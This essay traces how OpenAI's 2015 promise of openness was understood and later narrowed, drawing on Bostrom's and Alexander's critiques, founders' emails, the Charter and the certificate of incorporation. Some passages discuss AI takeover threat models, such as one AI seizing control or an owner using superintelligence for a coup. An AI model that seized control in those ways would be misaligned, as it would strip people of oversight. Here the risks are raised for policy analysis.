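Even AIs that work as intended may interact badly. In the Flash Crash of 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, partly because simple trading programs were reacting to one another. Bostrom expected that advanced AIs might fail together in new ways and might be able to cooperate better than people can. He also doubted that a balance of power among them would last, because one AI or coalition might make a breakthrough that put it far ahead.

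Bostrom suggested that if several balanced AIs did make the world safer, a single developer might be best placed to build them, because it could make sure they were equally capable. But that developer would then own them all, which would defeat the founders' purpose.

### A world with nobody in charge

Bostrom's most serious political worry is that openness makes a singleton less likely. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and has effective control over matters such as taxation and territory. The alternative is a multipolar outcome, in which many independent actors have advanced AI and nobody can coordinate them. Because the agency could be a democratic world government rather than a dictator or a company, someone could share the founders' fear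 of rule by a few and still want a singleton.

A multipolar world would be especially dangerous if attack became much easier than defence. Bostrom imagines that biotechnology makes it cheap to design a microbe that devastates the natural environment, but very expensive to protect against one. Somebody would probably release it eventually, whether by accident, as blackmail, in a war or out of a wish to end the world. As with reckless developers, the more people who can do it, the more likely one of them will. Altman's majority of good AIs could punish the culprit, but this would not help if nobody could stop the microbe.

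Supporters of unrestricted AI development can reply that AI favours defence, reasoning that *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) attributes to people who want developers to keep releasing model weights. The paper's own "Multipolar Strategy" would also preserve several centres of power, but through deterrence between states and limits on the spread of AI. Someone can therefore oppose both a monopoly on AI and giving it to everyone.

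Bostrom also worried that nobody in a multipolar world could protect digital minds, meaning AIs whose lives can go well or badly. Suppose a digital worker costs $1 an hour to run and earns $5. Its owner and competitors have a reason to make more copies until earnings fall to about $1. The workers then have to work as hard as possible just to cover their electricity and hardware. A country that required better treatment might lose the business to one that did not, since software can move abroad much more easily than people.

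These are good reasons to want some form of global coordination, but they don't show that closed development would produce a good form of it. A singleton is different from rule by a few, but either could arise from one developer getting far ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a state with a decisive lead in superintelligence could replace the present system of independent countries with a hierarchy. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that even if the United States won a race to superintelligence, its victory would be unlikely to preserve liberal democracy.

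Bostrom hoped that a small number of AI owners might agree more easily on a system of global cooperation than a large number would. His negative verdict on the politics of openness depends on how likely this is compared with one owner taking over, which he did not estimate.

### Whose future counts?

The verdict on openness also depends on how much weight a person gives to future generations. Bostrom judged openness by its long-term effect on existential risk. In a note, he says that a closer race is easier to defend for someone who gives priority to people now alive, because it makes the benefits of AI more likely to spread widely. A civilisation with superintelligence might be so rich that even a tiny share of its wealth would give a person almost everything they could use. Going from nothing to a small share would then matter far more to that person than going from a small share to a large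 one.

An example with invented figures shows how this can change the answer. Suppose a closed race has a 10 per cent chance of ending in extinction and, if it doesn't, a 20 per cent chance of benefiting everyone. An open race has a 20 per cent chance of ending in extinction and, if it doesn't, an 80 per cent chance of benefiting everyone. An ordinary person now alive has an 18 per cent chance of benefiting from the closed race and a 64 per cent chance from the open one. Someone who cares mainly about whether future generations exist will prefer the closed race, which gives humanity a 90 per cent chance of survival instead of 80. They might change their mind if they thought life under a few permanent rulers would be nearly as bad as extinction.

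In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) returned to the interests of people now alive. He compared developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, and found that even a high chance of catastrophe was often worth accepting. But under many of his assumptions, it is best to develop superintelligence quickly and then pause briefly before fully using it. A close race could make that pause impossible. His earlier note omits this reason for people now alive to be wary of openness. Haggstrom, a 58-year-old mathematician who worries about his own chances of reaching 65, finds the case for hurrying "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

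### When would the founders be right?

Bostrom describes assumptions under which openness could make the world safer by producing many AIs. Different developers would have to give their AIs different goals, and those differences would have to protect people even if the AIs had the same design. Every AI would also have to be too weak to seize control, alone or with allies. The AIs would then compete for customers and investors by offering people good terms, much as companies do. Independent developers would naturally choose different goals, but a single developer would have little reason to build an AI that worked for somebody else.

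This arrangement would also need a state strong enough to make the AIs obey the law. Bostrom thought that without one, the world might resemble seventeenth-century Europe, with the AIs as the strong states and human populations as small principalities hoping to be on the winning side.

His argument about computers suggests that a state might stay strong enough if computing power is scarce, because governments can afford a lot of it and published algorithms let them use it as well as any company can. The founders' plan therefore works best if computers matter more than secret ideas and takeoff is slow. It also requires developers to have largely solved the control problem. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) makes this last condition explicit, arguing that if AIs do what their owners intend, regulators can use open models to restrain corporations, and consumers can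 use them to protect their own interests.

Alexander thought monopoly too mild a danger to justify taking risks with safety, and he joked in *Should AI Be Open?* about a dystopia "where rich people had nicer things than the rest of us". Bostrom also worried more about safety than monopoly, but he treated a lower chance of monopoly as a real advantage, with good reason. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns of "snap coups", in which the owner of a superintelligence overthrows the government that was supposed to regulate it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) quotes Sutskever as saying that AI could create "infinitely stable dictatorships".

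*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) concedes that having many AIs creates more places for something to go wrong, but points out that if the only powerful AI has a subtle fault, nothing else can correct it. This is the best safety argument for the founders' view, provided the other AIs don't share the fault.

Musk gave a further reason in September 2016, when Altman interviewed him for Y Combinator (*Elon Musk on How to Build the Future*). He said that even if a small group had good intentions, a dictator or a foreign intelligence agency might steal its AI. Dr. Good would therefore have to keep spies out as well as build a safe system. Openness removes the advantage of stealing the AI, but only by giving everyone a copy, including the dictator, who may have a whole country's computers to run it on.

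In the same interview, Musk said that spreading AI widely would have to be combined with a fast connection between computers and the human brain. If anyone who wanted to could merge with AI, he argued, there would be no separate AI to control, because "we are the AI, collectively". This would answer Bostrom's comparison with the vanished human species, since people would be among the powerful minds. But merging would not stop some of those people from attacking others, and Musk's case for openness would depend on an invention that did not yet exist.

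## How did OpenAI's founders answer, and could a lab be open only at first?

Alexander's essay reached OpenAI's leaders within about two weeks. Ilya Sutskever, the research director, accepted its conclusion that OpenAI should share less of its work as it came closer to building advanced AI, and Musk agreed in one word. In his paper, Bostrom argued that this kind of plan has a difficulty, because people have little reason to rely on a laboratory's promise to share if it can stop whenever it chooses.

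### The emails of 2 January 2016

On 2 January 2016, Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, emailed Musk about the many interviews in which Musk, Altman and others at OpenAI had praised open-sourcing AI. Hassabis wrote that openness was not "some sort of panacea" for the safety problem, and that there were good arguments that OpenAI's approach was "actually very dangerous". He linked to *Should AI Be Open?* for the more obvious arguments, said there were others, and asked Musk to respond.

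OpenAI hid the sender's name when it published the exchange in 2024. A document from the trial in Musk's lawsuit, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), shows the name.

Hassabis had his own interests at stake. On the day OpenAI launched, three weeks earlier, Altman had told Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone joining the new laboratory, and that its people were "literally cornering" researchers at the NIPS conference. Hassabis stood to gain from reading OpenAI's papers, but he could also lose staff to OpenAI and face more competitors who had read the same papers. His motives don't affect whether the argument is right, though, and he had taken it from a blogger who did not run a rival laboratory.

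Musk forwarded the email to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever within six minutes. Sutskever answered 48 minutes later, and Musk replied to him five minutes after that. The published emails include no answer to Hassabis.

Sutskever began by summarising Alexander's essay. He wrote that if there is a hard takeoff, and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, then open-sourcing everything makes it easy for an unscrupulous person with enormous computing power to build an unsafe one. This is a fair summary of Alexander's main argument, but it leaves out his case that a monopoly would be a fairly mild danger. The word "unscrupulous" also suggests more malice than Alexander had in mind, since he feared careless people too. Sutskever did not dispute any of the premises, though he did not say how likely he thought a hard takeoff was.

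He then predicted that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open." He said the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from the fruits of AI once it was built, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". In parentheses, he added that sharing everything was still "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes".

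Musk's whole reply was "Yup". He had received the plan and raised no objection, but the reply doesn't make clear how carefully he had considered it, or whether he was agreeing with the prediction, the definition or the remark about recruitment.

In its 2024 post about Musk, OpenAI quoted the email as proof that he had understood the mission did not require open-sourcing artificial general intelligence (AGI), its usual term for the human-level AI it hoped to build. The main text of the post stops quoting just before the parentheses, so it includes OpenAI's intention to share the benefits all along but omits Sutskever's stated reason for sharing the science, which was to attract staff.

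That reason is quite different from the one the founders gave at the launch, when they argued that many AIs would be safer than one. Altman had made the safety argument to Musk privately in June 2015, and Brockman repeated it in March 2016, so it would be unfair to conclude from a quick email that the founders had never believed it. But in that email, Sutskever treated openness as a policy that served a practical purpose in OpenAI's early years, and he expected to give it up.

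### What the founders told the press in 2016

In March 2016 a fact-checker at Wired asked Brockman whether it would be accurate to say that OpenAI was giving away all of its research. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes the answer he drafted and sent to Musk for approval. Brockman wrote that OpenAI believed giving away its research was best in the short term, but that in the longer term "it might be better not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". He also wrote that OpenAI would in all cases give away "all the benefits of all of our research". Musk replied, "Sounds good".

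The draft was franker than Altman's statement to Levy that everything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone, but milder than Sutskever's email. Sutskever expected OpenAI to become less open in general, whereas Brockman described a possible exception for dangerous technology, and the word "immediately" suggests a delay more than a refusal. Brockman also didn't mention recruitment. Members of the public who read his answer could reasonably have expected OpenAI to publish nearly everything and hold back the occasional dangerous result.

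Brockman promised to share more of the benefits than Sutskever had. Sutskever wrote that everyone should benefit, which OpenAI could achieve while keeping most of the gains, as long as it spread the rest widely. Brockman wrote that OpenAI would give away all the gains. In 2016 OpenAI was a non-profit with no shareholders, so this promise was at least possible to keep.

Musk described OpenAI's purpose differently again. In April 2016 the New York Times asked him to respond to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, who had called fears about AI "hysterical". Musk wrote to an aide that the reason for creating OpenAI was that people should approach AI with caution and spread its power widely, so that no single company or person controlled it. He didn't mention code or papers, but distributing power is a more demanding aim than distributing benefits, because a company can make everybody richer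 while keeping all the power.

### A promise that OpenAI could withdraw

Bostrom saw the appeal of a lab being open at first and closing later, provided it closed in time. Research published long before superintelligence would probably have spread by then anyway, so early openness would do little to make the final race closer, and it would give people useful technology sooner.

One of the main reasons for favouring openness was the hope that it would stop a single developer from keeping the benefits of advanced AI to itself. A laboratory that keeps the option of closing could still become a monopoly. Bostrom concludes that if a policy of openness is reversible, "it cannot serve as a credible commitment to ...". A credible commitment is a promise that others can rely on because whoever makes it can't easily withdraw it.

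This matters for safety as well as fairness, because a promise to share makes a race less desperate only if rivals believe it. The 2013 race model illustrates how much belief matters. When the teams can see one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose that the lead is 0.2, and that enmity is 1 if the winner keeps everything but only 0.2 if the winner shares. If each team thinks the other will keep its promise to share with probability q, then

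e = 0.2q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 − 0.8q

| How likely the teams think sharing is | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| 90% | 0.28 | 0.71 | 29% |
| 50% | 0.6 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 0% | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

In this example, a promise that the teams half believe is not much better than no promise, and even a 10 per cent doubt raises the chance of disaster from zero to 29 per cent. The numbers are invented, however, and a longer lead would allow for some doubt.

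Bostrom also considered what would happen if a laboratory could not easily stop being open, which he called "lock-in". This could happen if early openness became a custom among researchers, or if a developer made commitments that were hard to escape. Rivals could then count on sharing in the benefits, so they might cooperate, but the final race would be closer because the leading laboratory would still be publishing.

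The easier it is for OpenAI to stop being open, the better Sutskever's plan works against Dr. Amoral, but the less anyone can rely on OpenAI's openness to prevent a monopoly. Bostrom still thought that people who opposed openness in the late stages might reasonably support it in the early ones, because it has fewer drawbacks then. But they would have to support it for its near-term benefits, without counting on it to determine who controls superintelligence.

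Sutskever and Brockman used similar reasoning themselves in September 2017, when the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company. Musk wanted initial control of the company and said this would "change quickly". Sutskever and Brockman replied that he might keep absolute control "despite current intent to the contrary", and that it was a bad idea to create a structure in which he could become a dictator if he chose. According to notes by Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between, they wanted an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would control AGI.

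They didn't want to depend on Musk's intentions, because he could change them once he had the power, but they did not accuse him of lying about them. The public could have raised the same objection to OpenAI, but it had no part in the negotiations and could not reject the terms.

### Openness as a way to hire

Bostrom agreed with Sutskever that openness helps a laboratory hire. He thought the freedom to publish mattered most to the most talented young researchers, who had the most to gain from showing what they could do. A laboratory also learns how good its work is when outsiders can compare it with theirs. Bostrom left these advantages out of his conclusion because he was asking what was good for the world, and they give a laboratory reason to publish whether or not it cares about the world.

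OpenAI needed help with hiring. In February 2016, Brockman told Musk that OpenAI was offering new recruits $175,000 a year plus a $125,000 bonus. One researcher who was close to accepting earned $800,000 at Facebook, much of it in shares. But the freedom to publish can't have made up for the whole difference in pay, because Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Baidu also let their researchers present their work. OpenAI also offered a cause. On launch day, Altman reported that his recruits were telling one another to "bring on the deepmind offers", since DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side.

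If OpenAI's staff had joined largely because it was open, some might have resisted or left when it closed. Recruiting them would then have locked OpenAI into openness a little, which the plan was meant to avoid. But this commitment was weak, because a laboratory that becomes rich can replace the people who leave. By January 2018, Brockman was telling Musk that OpenAI lost people "pretty much only" over pay, a problem it could solve with more money rather than more openness.

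### When would a laboratory have to close?

In his email, Sutskever gives no test for deciding when AI is close enough for OpenAI to become less open. The date matters because a laboratory that has published everything has no lead in ideas when it stops publishing, and has to build one from then on.

Suppose that the leading laboratory stops publishing T years before it finishes its AI. Its nearest rival has equally good computers and starts with the same published knowledge, but works at only a fraction, v, of the leader's speed. When the leader finishes, the rival still has (1 − v)T years of work left, measured at the leader's pace. The rival is slower, so it takes longer, and the leader is ahead by

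lead = T(1 − v)/v

If the rival works at 80 per cent of the leader's speed, closing two years before the end gives a lead of six months, which is how long the leader needs for its control work in Bostrom's example of a laboratory that wants to pause. Closing six months before the end gives a lead of only about six weeks. If the rival is just as fast, closing produces no lead.

This calculation is simplified, but it shows why a laboratory can't wait until superintelligence is clearly near. It may have to stop publishing years in advance, based on a forecast that is hardest to make in a hard takeoff, the case that worried Sutskever. In July 2017 he told Musk and Brockman that in as little as four years, a single overnight experiment might use so much computing power that, given the right algorithm, there was "an actual chance of waking up to AGI". He expected finding the algorithm to take another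 two to four years of such experiments. If AGI might arrive overnight, OpenAI would have to stop sharing its research while its systems still looked harmless, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it was acting out of caution or greed.

OpenAI also had no reason to think it was the fastest. Musk told its staff on launch day that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin" by other organisations. Keeping its research secret would not have put OpenAI ahead of Google, though it might have kept useful findings from less capable and less careful groups.

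In a note, Bostrom raises the possibility that a laboratory should start closed. If it is easier to go from closed to open than from open to closed, then starting open uses up an option that would have been valuable later. Opening is probably easier, because a laboratory can publish secret work later but can't take back work it has already published. Closing may also upset staff, donors and the public, whereas few people complain when a secretive company becomes more open.

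But a laboratory that starts closed gives up the near-term benefits of sharing, and in 2015 a closed OpenAI might have struggled to hire good researchers. Outsiders would also have had less evidence for judging its intentions. Bostrom doesn't say which consideration is stronger. For a new laboratory that is short of staff and far from superintelligence, starting open looks like the better choice, provided it tells people from the beginning that it intends to stop being open.

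### Does sharing the benefits solve the problem?

Sutskever's definition of "open" is a better answer to Alexander's criticism than to Bostrom's. Under that definition, OpenAI could give people the benefits of AI, such as cheaper medicine or a share of the profits, and keep the science to itself. Those benefits wouldn't help a careless developer like Alexander's Dr. Amoral build a superintelligence, so Alexander's argument about publishing wouldn't apply.

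The definition abandons the founders' argument that many independent AIs would keep one another in check. It also does not solve the problem of commitment. OpenAI would share the benefits "after" somebody had built AI, and by then the laboratory that built it might no longer need recruits, donors or public goodwill. In 2016 outsiders could check whether OpenAI was still publishing papers, but not whether it would share the benefits of an AI that did not yet exist.

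A laboratory could make the promise more reliable by putting it into contracts. Bostrom suggested that competing developers might own shares in one another, so that each would profit if another won. They might also form joint research ventures, or appoint a neutral party to monitor their progress and settle disputes. These arrangements give Sutskever's position its strongest form, because a laboratory could keep its science secret and still be bound to share the proceeds.

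OpenAI took a step in this direction in March 2019, when it created a company to raise money from investors. In the draft announcement that Altman sent to Musk, OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. An investor who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above that would belong to the original non-profit. Investors and employees also had to sign agreements that put OpenAI's mission before their own financial stakes.

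The cap on investors' returns was set by contract, which made it harder to withdraw than an encouragement to publish. But the public would have received nothing until the investors had become extremely rich, and the cap did not determine how the non-profit would spend the rest. It was also less permanent than it seemed, since OpenAI replaced it with ordinary shares when it restructured in 2025.

In its 2024 post, OpenAI described shared benefits more modestly, as "widely-available beneficial tools". One example was Digital Green, an organisation that used OpenAI's technology to cut the cost of advising farmers in Kenya and India to a hundredth of what it had been. This is a real benefit, but a company with a useful product brings such benefits in the normal course of finding customers, so the example tells us little about whether OpenAI would share when sharing was against its interests.

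### From less publishing to open weights

By 2017 OpenAI had several reasons besides superintelligence to become less open. Its leaders had concluded that AGI would require billions of dollars' worth of computing a year. Sutskever wanted to increase OpenAI's stock of graphics chips from 600 to 5,000, and to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", if possible through exclusive access to a new design. That aim fit poorly with the idea of many equal AIs. Musk also worried about espionage. In July he forwarded an article about China's plans to lead the world in AI and wrote, "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop."

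Openness was meanwhile helping the rival that OpenAI had been founded to counter. That same month, Sutskever reported that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's algorithms to teach simulated figures to run and jump over obstacles. He listed this among OpenAI's achievements. But in January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member who had left to run AI at Tesla, warned Musk that Google could copy any published advance almost immediately and apply it with far more computing power. He wrote that if OpenAI couldn't seriously compete and continued to do its research in the open, "you might in fact be making things worse".

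Karpathy's objection is closer to Lawrence's than to Alexander's, and it gave OpenAI a reason to stop being open even if nobody was about to build a dangerous AI.

On the same day, Brockman wrote to Musk in defence of OpenAI's record. Google had submitted 83 papers to a leading conference. OpenAI had submitted far fewer because, Brockman explained, "We don't encourage paper writing". Two years earlier he had signed a launch post that said researchers would be strongly encouraged to publish. This was a marked change of emphasis, though not quite a contradiction, because the launch post also counted code and blog posts as publishing, and Brockman still wanted people to see OpenAI as a provider of public goods.

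OpenAI made the change official in April 2018 with its Charter, a statement of principles. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes the draft that Altman sent to Musk a week before the Charter's release. OpenAI still published most of its research, but it expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce its "traditional publishing in the future". It planned to share more of its work on safety, policy and standards. Musk, who had left the board in February, replied to the draft, "Sounds fine".

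The Charter publicly stated roughly what Sutskever had told his colleagues 27 months earlier. It also followed Bostrom's advice fairly closely on what to share and what to hold back. It set no date or threshold for publishing less, so readers still couldn't tell how OpenAI would decide when to do so.

In a more unusual promise, the draft Charter said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. This could reduce the pressure to cut corners more directly than publishing papers would, although OpenAI would decide which projects qualified. DeepMind was the obvious candidate, but Sutskever and Brockman had told Musk the previous September that they too were afraid Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship".

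The first prominent example of OpenAI's more cautious policy came in February 2019 with GPT-2, a program trained to predict the next word in a text. Given an opening, it could write several more paragraphs of plausible prose. OpenAI published a paper and a version about a twelfth of the full size, but withheld the full model because people might use it to produce fake news, spam or impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

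This staged release differed from Sutskever's plan in two ways. First, GPT-2 was nowhere near superintelligence, and OpenAI was worried about people misusing a working program, the danger Alexander had represented with Dr. Evil. Second, OpenAI moved from closed to open, which is easier than the reverse. It could watch how people used each version and stop if the results were bad, although it could not recall what it had already released. This was a sensible way to handle an uncertain risk, but it required OpenAI to be willing to finish the process, as it was with GPT-2.

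OpenAI did not do the same with GPT-3, a much larger successor introduced in 2020. It published a paper about the model but kept the weights private and sold access over the internet. By then it had investors, so withholding the weights protected a product as well as limiting misuse, and outsiders could no longer easily tell which reason mattered more.

Altman returned to the idea of open release in October 2022. In an email to OpenAI's board (quoted from the trial documents in Willison, 2026), he proposed releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do this before Stability, which had recently released a popular image generator, or anyone else did. He gave the board a reason he had not given Levy, writing that the release would help discourage others from releasing similar models and that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get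 funded".

Bostrom had cited an economic model in which a philanthropist's free inventions displace commercial research. He treated this as a possible drawback of generosity, but Altman treated it as an advantage. If it worked, fewer well-funded rivals would be close behind OpenAI, which might give it more time for safety work. But in 2015 Altman had presented openness as a way to ensure that many people had powerful AI, and now he was considering it as a way to have fewer competitors. The email doesn't show what the board thought of the proposal. OpenAI did not release an AI model of the kind it proposed for almost three years.

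In Stratechery's 2025 *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, even a sympathetic interviewer asked whether the shift away from openness had been unnecessary and perhaps bad for OpenAI's business. Altman hinted that open-source models were on the way. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Anyone may download, use and change the two models' weights, but OpenAI did not release their training data or the weights of its strongest models.

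Sutskever had expected OpenAI to share everything at first and less as AI became more powerful. Instead, OpenAI came to sell access to its best models and give away weaker ones. It gives up little of its lead this way. Users can keep running gpt-oss whatever OpenAI decides later, which they couldn't do with a model available only through a website, but they have no right to the next model.

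## What do the critiques show about how the promise was understood?

Most of the critics thought OpenAI meant to give away its research and code, though few described a promise without exceptions. They wrote years before OpenAI and Musk began arguing in court, in 2024, about what OpenAI had promised in 2015. In that dispute, both sides had reasons to be selective. It helped Musk if the promise was broad and firm, and it helped OpenAI if "open" had only ever meant sharing the benefits of AI.

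### What the critics thought OpenAI was offering

*Will OpenAI inadvertently create the problem it is trying to solve* (2015), a blog post from 26 December, gives the bluntest account. Its author wrote that OpenAI's purpose was "to do top notch AI research and open source it", so that many AIs would balance out any bad one. The author asked whether anyone would publish nuclear technology on the theory that more good people than bad would then have bombs. The author had not worried about a killer AI until OpenAI existed.

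Alexander thought the promise covered AI findings in general. He thought it extended even to the complete program for a superintelligence, because Altman had told Levy that this would be open source. But at the end of *Should AI Be Open?* he hoped that OpenAI had a process for deciding which results not to share "too quickly". That hope makes sense only if he thought the policy left room for judgment, or that the founders might still change it. "Too quickly" also suggests a delay rather than permanent secrecy, which is close to what Brockman wrote for Wired's fact-checker three months later.

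Bostrom wrote that openness was built into OpenAI's "brand identity". He was describing how OpenAI presented itself, not necessarily what it had to do. He also discussed laboratories that start open and close later, so he did not assume that an open laboratory would stay open.

Hassabis told Musk that he had seen many interviews in which OpenAI's leaders praised open-sourcing AI. Patrick Lin, the philosopher who asked who would define a good outcome, focused on OpenAI's goals instead. In the remarks that the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2015) reproduced, he quoted its aims of "a good outcome for all" and of benefiting humanity as a whole, and did not mention code. Of the early critics, Lin came closest to Sutskever's later definition, in which "open" meant that everyone should benefit, but he did not suggest that these goals explained OpenAI's name.

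| Observer | What they thought OpenAI would share | What they relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence, 14 December 2015 | Code and papers | Apparently the launch announcement |
| Lin, 15 December 2015 | A good outcome for everyone | OpenAI's stated aims |
| Alexander, 17 December 2015 | Findings and programs, perhaps with some delays | The Levy interview and the launch announcement |
| The blogger of 26 December 2015 | All its research, as open source | Not stated, but the argument matches the Levy interview |
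| Hassabis, 2 January 2016 | AI, as open source | Interviews with Musk, Altman and others |
| Bostrom, 2016 | Openness as part of its public image | The Levy interview, among other things |
| Krakovna, August 2016 | No definite promise | The announcement, Alexander's essay and Bostrom's paper |
| Two of Hoffman's readers, 2017 | Whatever was safe to release | People close to OpenAI, and statements by Sutskever and Brockman |

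People who had talked to OpenAI's staff, or had followed their later statements, described a more cautious policy than people who had read the launch interviews. So by 2017, and perhaps earlier, OpenAI's staff were giving acquaintances a more guarded account than Altman had given Levy.

### How far can the critics serve as witnesses?

The critics' main advantage is that they wrote at the time. Musk and Altman had to recall in 2026 what they had meant in 2015, after a bitter quarrel and with billions of dollars at stake. Alexander published his essay the week after the launch, and a copy of the older text survives even though he revised it.

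The critics also wanted different things. Alexander thought open code was dangerous, while Lawrence thought it was admirable but not enough. Hibbard wanted "overwhelming public opinion" in favour of transparency. Hassabis ran a competing laboratory. Lawrence described much the same plan to publish code as the opponents of openness did, and he had no motive to exaggerate it, as they might have, to make OpenAI look reckless.

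The critiques are most reliable as a record of what OpenAI said. Alexander quoted long passages of the Levy interview, and the Future of Life Institute and MIRI preserved the launch sentence with the word "safely". Without those copies and a comment from Alexander's reader James Babcock, it would be hard to show that OpenAI had ever qualified the sentence.

The critics' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them relied on the same interview. Alexander quoted it at length, and Bostrom quoted Musk's part of it. The blogger who wrote on 26 December repeated the interview's argument that many AIs would balance one another. He or she may also have taken the nuclear comparison from Alexander, who had made a similar one nine days earlier. Hibbard was replying to Alexander, so he adds almost nothing about what OpenAI had said.

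Critics' reports are stronger evidence of what Altman meant if they come from separate sources. Suppose, using invented figures, that a critic who has read the interview has a 95 per cent chance of reporting a promise to open-source everything if Altman fully meant what he said, and an 80 per cent chance if he was speaking loosely. After one such report, a reader who first thought the two equally likely should be about 54 per cent confident that he meant it. Ten reports would raise this to 85 per cent if the critics had separate sources, but would leave it at about 54 per cent if they had all read the same interview, since the last nine would only confirm what the interview said.

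Besides the Levy interview, Altman gave one to Vanity Fair, which published it four days after the launch. *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a complaint about OpenAI from a group of non-profits, foundations and labour leaders, quotes him as saying in that interview that a profit motive would create "misaligned incentives". Hassabis was therefore right to refer to more than one interview, and he may have been relying on statements that Alexander had not seen.

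Critics also tend to choose the version of a plan that is easiest to attack, and taking Altman literally suited Alexander's argument. But Alexander could do that without distorting anything Altman had said.

The critics could not have known about Altman's private proposal for withholding dangerous technology. If they misunderstood him, their misunderstanding is evidence of what he said, not of what he had decided to do.

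The critiques are better evidence of what the founders knew about their audience. Musk forwarded Hassabis's email on 2 January 2016, and from then on all four leading founders knew that the head of the most important rival laboratory thought they were promising to open-source AI. In his reply, Sutskever did not tell his colleagues that Hassabis and Alexander had misunderstood the promise.

OpenAI gave the public some warning before its April 2018 Charter, on its early mission page and in remarks by Sutskever and Brockman. But it kept a name that many people took to mean open source, and the founders had a practical reason not to correct them, because they needed to recruit. This makes it hard to blame the critics for their interpretation, though it doesn't make that interpretation a binding promise.

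### What the certificate of incorporation says

OpenAI made a more formal statement of its purpose in its certificate of incorporation, which Delaware received on 8 December 2015, three days before the launch. A certificate of incorporation creates a corporation under American state law and, for a charity, also limits what the organisation may do with its money. OpenAI later attached a copy to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which it sent to the office that supervises charities in California.

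The third article states that the corporation's specific purpose is to provide funding for "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". It also states that the resulting technology "will benefit the public" and that the corporation "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". The critics based their arguments on the interviews and the launch post, and did not discuss this clause.

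The clause shows that Lawrence and Alexander were right on one important point. Releasing code was part of the plan and not only something they had inferred from the name. The clause mentions public benefit and open-sourcing separately, as two things the corporation would do. Sutskever's email of January 2016 treated openness as a matter of sharing the benefits, but if it meant only that in December 2015, there was no reason for the clause to mention open source. Altman also used the term "open source" with Levy, and it had a settled meaning among programmers.

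On the strength of the promise, the clause is much closer to the launch post than to the interview. "Will seek to" commits OpenAI to an effort and not a result. "When applicable" is vaguer still, and the certificate does not define it. It could mean any of the following:

- whenever OpenAI has produced something that it is possible to open-source, such as a program
- whenever open-sourcing would be good for the public
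- whenever the board decides to do it

The blogger of 26 December believed something close to the first meaning. The third would make the clause almost empty, so it is hard to see why anyone would have included it. The second seems the most natural, because the words "for the public benefit" come just before. On that reading, OpenAI could withhold a program that was too dangerous to release, but keeping one private only to protect its income would be harder to justify. GPT-3, which it kept private in 2020, is a difficult case because OpenAI had both reasons.

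The certificate doesn't specify who decides when open-sourcing is applicable, but the bylaws give all of the corporation's powers to its board. The registration form from August 2017 lists three directors, including Altman and Musk. So Musk was one of the few people with authority over that decision until he left the board the following February.

Altman had wanted the bylaws to require the board's consent before OpenAI released technology that might endanger humanity. The bylaws in the 2017 filing have headings for meetings, committees, officers and grants, but none for releasing technology, so if OpenAI adopted his rule, it did not give the rule its own section. The board could still have withheld dangerous work under its general powers, but a member of the public who read the documents would not have found the safety exception the founders had discussed.

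The registration form also has a newer description of OpenAI's work, in which OpenAI "wants to openly share its plans and capabilities along the way". Plans and capabilities are different from code, and Bostrom had worried less about sharing them. By August 2017 OpenAI was sending the state of California a fairly cautious description of its openness together with a founding document that still mentioned open source.

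People who discuss the clause now often make it sound firmer than it is. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* describes OpenAI's charter as committing it to open-source technology, so that others could freely use its models, code and research. OpenAI has its own reasons to prefer looser wording. In its answer to Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI (2025) misquoted "when applicable" as "where applicable", a slip that barely changes the meaning. It argued that the clause fitted the founders' private discussions, citing the June 2015 exchange in which Altman and Musk agreed to keep discussing what to open-source, and the "Yup" email.

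The June exchange does fit, since people who planned to release everything would have had nothing to discuss. The email is less useful for interpreting the clause because Sutskever wrote it 25 days after the certificate and mostly described what OpenAI should do in the future.

### How "open source" became "distribute"

OpenAI amended the certificate on 23 April 2020. The new version, which the *Petition for Attorney General Action* quotes, gives OpenAI's purpose as ensuring that "artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". It still says the resulting technology will benefit the public, but it no longer mentions open source. Instead, the corporation "will seek to distribute it for the public benefit when applicable".

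"Distribute" covers more than "open source". A company can distribute a program by publishing its code or by selling access over the internet while keeping the code private. OpenAI did the latter with GPT-3, which it launched two months after the amendment. The timing suggests that OpenAI changed its legal purpose to fit its business, though it may also have wanted the certificate to match the 2018 Charter, since the amended certificate repeated the Charter's mission.

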